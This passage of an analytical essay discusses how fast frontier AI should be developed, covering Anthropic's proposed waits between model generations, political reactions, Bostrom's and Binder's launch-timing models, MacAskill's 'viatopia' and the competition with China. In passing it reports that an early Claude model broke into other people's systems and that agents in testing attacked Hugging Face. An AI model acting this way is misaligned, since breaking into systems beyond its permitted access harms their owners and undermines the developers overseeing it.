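The same ten generations take about 1,170 days, or a little over three years, with nine 90-day waits between them, and about 486 days with nine 14-day waits. However good the models get, 90-day waits allow at most about four generations a year, while 14-day waits allow at most twenty-six.

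Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so it could improve security and alignment. The cost to the company is hard to judge. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors weren't alarmed, but a day's trading is weak evidence.

### Opposition from both sides

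Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. President Trump rejected a slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, on the blog The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

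Other critics distrust whoever would set the pace. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the November essay, quotes the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials with power to stop it. Le Pogam also expects the leading companies to write rules that keep competitors out. Large companies can afford lawyers more easily than small ones, but that seems a better reason to limit the rules to the most powerful models than to have no rules.

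Representative Greg Casar thinks pacing is too weak, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law to ban superintelligence. In *Part 2*, Amodei calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes developers can build it safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Amodei asserts this last point without defending it. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that China joined. If so, the two disagree mainly about what is feasible.

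New federal rules are unlikely to come quickly. Legislation has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can still veto their bills.

### Could going faster be safer?

In an economic model that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020 and later developed with Philip Trammell, faster growth can make humanity more likely to survive. As Bostrom (2026) summarises the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, when people get richer, extra spending on ordinary goods adds less to their lives, while staying alive remains just as valuable, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. A society is in most danger when it can already build weapons capable of destroying it but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection.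 Faster growth can shorten that period, which may outweigh some extra danger in the near term.

The hazard formula shows how this could work. Let A be the level of technology, v the speed at which it rises, and λ(A) the yearly hazard at each level. A society spends a time of dA/v at each small step, so its total hazard is

(1/v) × ∫ λ(A) dA

Getting through a dangerous period twice as fast roughly halves the total risk, provided the yearly risk stays the same. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, society has an 82 per cent chance of surviving a period of 20 years and a 90 per cent chance if the period is shortened to ten.

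But the gain disappears if the faster pace doubles the yearly hazard, or if the danger is a step risk, as much of the danger Amodei describes seems to be. He also thinks safety work isn't keeping up with capabilities, and the growth model supports acceleration only if protection catches up.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom's own paper makes a more direct case against long delays. He considers only people alive today and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that without superintelligence people have on average 40 years left to live, and that a successful launch would cure ageing and give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, they gain expected years of life as long as the risk x of killing everyone satisfies

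(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x can be as high as 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

People can also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Let p be the current risk of a catastrophic launch, and let safety work reduce it at a proportional rate r. People die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. Differentiating Bostrom's formula for expected years of life shows that waiting is worthwhile as long as

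r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

The left side is how fast waiting reduces the risk of the launch. The right side is roughly the chance of dying while waiting and so missing a launch that would have succeeded. Solving for the best moment gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None | None | 20 years |
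| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays make sense when the initial risk is high and safety progress is moderately fast. Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, and it soon becomes unnecessary if progress is very fast.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore often recommends reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Tests improve the plan, since developers can launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

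His conclusions change with the assumptions, sometimes by a lot. If people value each year of life 3 per cent less than the one before, the eight-month delay in the table becomes about 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be much better, the best delay is shorter. Old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight also shortens the best delay.

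The delays in the table are too short because they assume a constant death rate of 1/40 a year. That rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the next few years. Among eight billion people, it would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number. With a rate of 0.9 per cent, which allows for people growing older while they wait, the eight-month delay becomes nearly ten years.

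Leaving out future generations has an even larger effect. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching against the background risk to humanity. Suppose the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the launch risk starts at 20 per cent, and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. Someone who wants only to maximise humanity's chance of survival should wait about 29 years, until the launch risk is 0.9 per cent. Under Bostrom's assumptions, a person who wants to live as long as possible should launch once the risk falls to 18.6 per cent.

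Binder worries that such self-interested actors would accept far more risk than is good for humanity, so spreading safety techniques might not always make the world safer. If a technique leads a reckless developer to launch sooner, it could do more harm than good.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom adds that he wouldn't argue it is correct to count only existing people.

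The comparison with surgery also has a weakness that better numbers wouldn't fix, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. The period before launch may also be less safe than Bostrom assumes. He places the catastrophic risk at the launch, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and hurrying to build a system brings that danger forward too.

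### Aiming for a place to stop and think

People can choose the order and pace more sensibly if they have some idea of where they want to end up. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society is on track for a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be. He argues against aiming for a perfect society because past designs for one look terrible to us now. People can recognise a state that would put them in a better position to choose a destination, even if they don't yet know which destination is best.

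MacAskill contrasts this with Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering", in which people fix the most urgent problems one at a time without a grand plan. He sees a lot of merit in that approach but doubts it can cope with the arrival of superintelligence. Many huge problems would come at once, and people would need some way to decide, for example, whether to hurry towards medical cures or slow down and improve their institutions.

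His provisional list of what viatopia would need starts with things that are useful whatever a society wants, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It also includes things that help a society choose well. Many futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments should tend to win. Finally, these arrangements should be hard to overturn.

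A well-run dictatorship could have every feature in the first group, so an observer would need the second group to tell the two apart. Those features are much harder to measure. People who disagree about ethics will often disagree about which arguments are better, so a government could count every victory for its own opinions as progress. Stability is also an ambiguous sign, because whatever protects a good arrangement from being overthrown could also protect a bad one from correction.

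Even the risk of catastrophe is hard to observe. A society with a 0.1 per cent risk each year has a 90 per cent chance of getting through a century safely, but one with a 1 per cent risk still has a 37 per cent chance. A century without a catastrophe would therefore be only modest evidence that the risk was low.

MacAskill leaves a concrete description to later essays, and he doesn't settle who would decide whether society had arrived. A government should probably not judge itself. One possible test is to ask people who want very different futures whether they each still have a fair chance of getting theirs. If Catholics, socialists and libertarians all say yes, the society has probably kept its options open. But the test leaves out anyone who can't answer, including animals, people not yet born and any digital minds that deserve moral consideration.

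A deeper difficulty is that MacAskill himself, with Moorhouse, has argued that careful reflection doesn't lead people towards the same values. If they are right, a society could meet every condition on the list and still miss the best futures. Viatopia would then be valuable mainly because it avoids irreversible mistakes, a more modest claim that is much easier to defend.

### What would have to be true?

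Changing the order helps only if it gives people longer with the protective technology before the dangerous one arrives. Suppose a tool for international negotiation is four years away and superintelligence is five, which leaves one year to use the tool. If investors then put billions into AI, the tool might arrive in three years and superintelligence in three and a half. People would have the tool sooner but only six months to use it. Many such tools run on the same models as other AI products, so their funders should estimate how much of the money will also speed up general capabilities.

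Time gained by slowing down is valuable only if somebody uses it to find and fix faults. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, and that the company has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Some of the time is therefore being used to look for faults, but the count doesn't show how many have been fixed. Mowshowitz says companies haven't given evaluators an employee's full access, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. He also asks who would have the authority to act on a bad audit.

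The length of the wait also matters. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that an early Claude model had broken into other people's systems in January. If its monitoring hadn't improved since, a wait of 14 or even 90 days would have been too short to find that fault before the model helped build another model.

Rivals can cancel the safety gained by waiting, because the fastest developer determines when a capability first exists. Suppose a careful company is three months ahead of a careless one. If the careful company launches now, the risk of disaster is 10 per cent, and each month it waits lowers that risk by one percentage point. If the careless company launches first, the risk is 20 per cent. The careful company can therefore reduce the risk to 8 per cent by waiting two months, but if it waits four, its rival launches first and the risk is 20 per cent. If both companies have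 to wait four months, the careful one still launches first, with a risk of 6 per cent.

Bostrom therefore finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its own lead by pausing, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up. He is warier of government-imposed pauses. They could last too long, or exempt military projects and so move the work into secret programmes. Computer hardware could also keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance explosively once the pause ended.

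Current leads are short. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") points out that Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing frontier models after promising to slow down.

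A law could make every American developer wait, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. If each 90-day wait delayed American progress by the full 90 days and Chinese developers didn't slow down, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations and a twelve-month lead after four.

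The American lead would last longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and stop its companies from training on the outputs of American models without permission. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and that the United States has room to be considerably more cautious.
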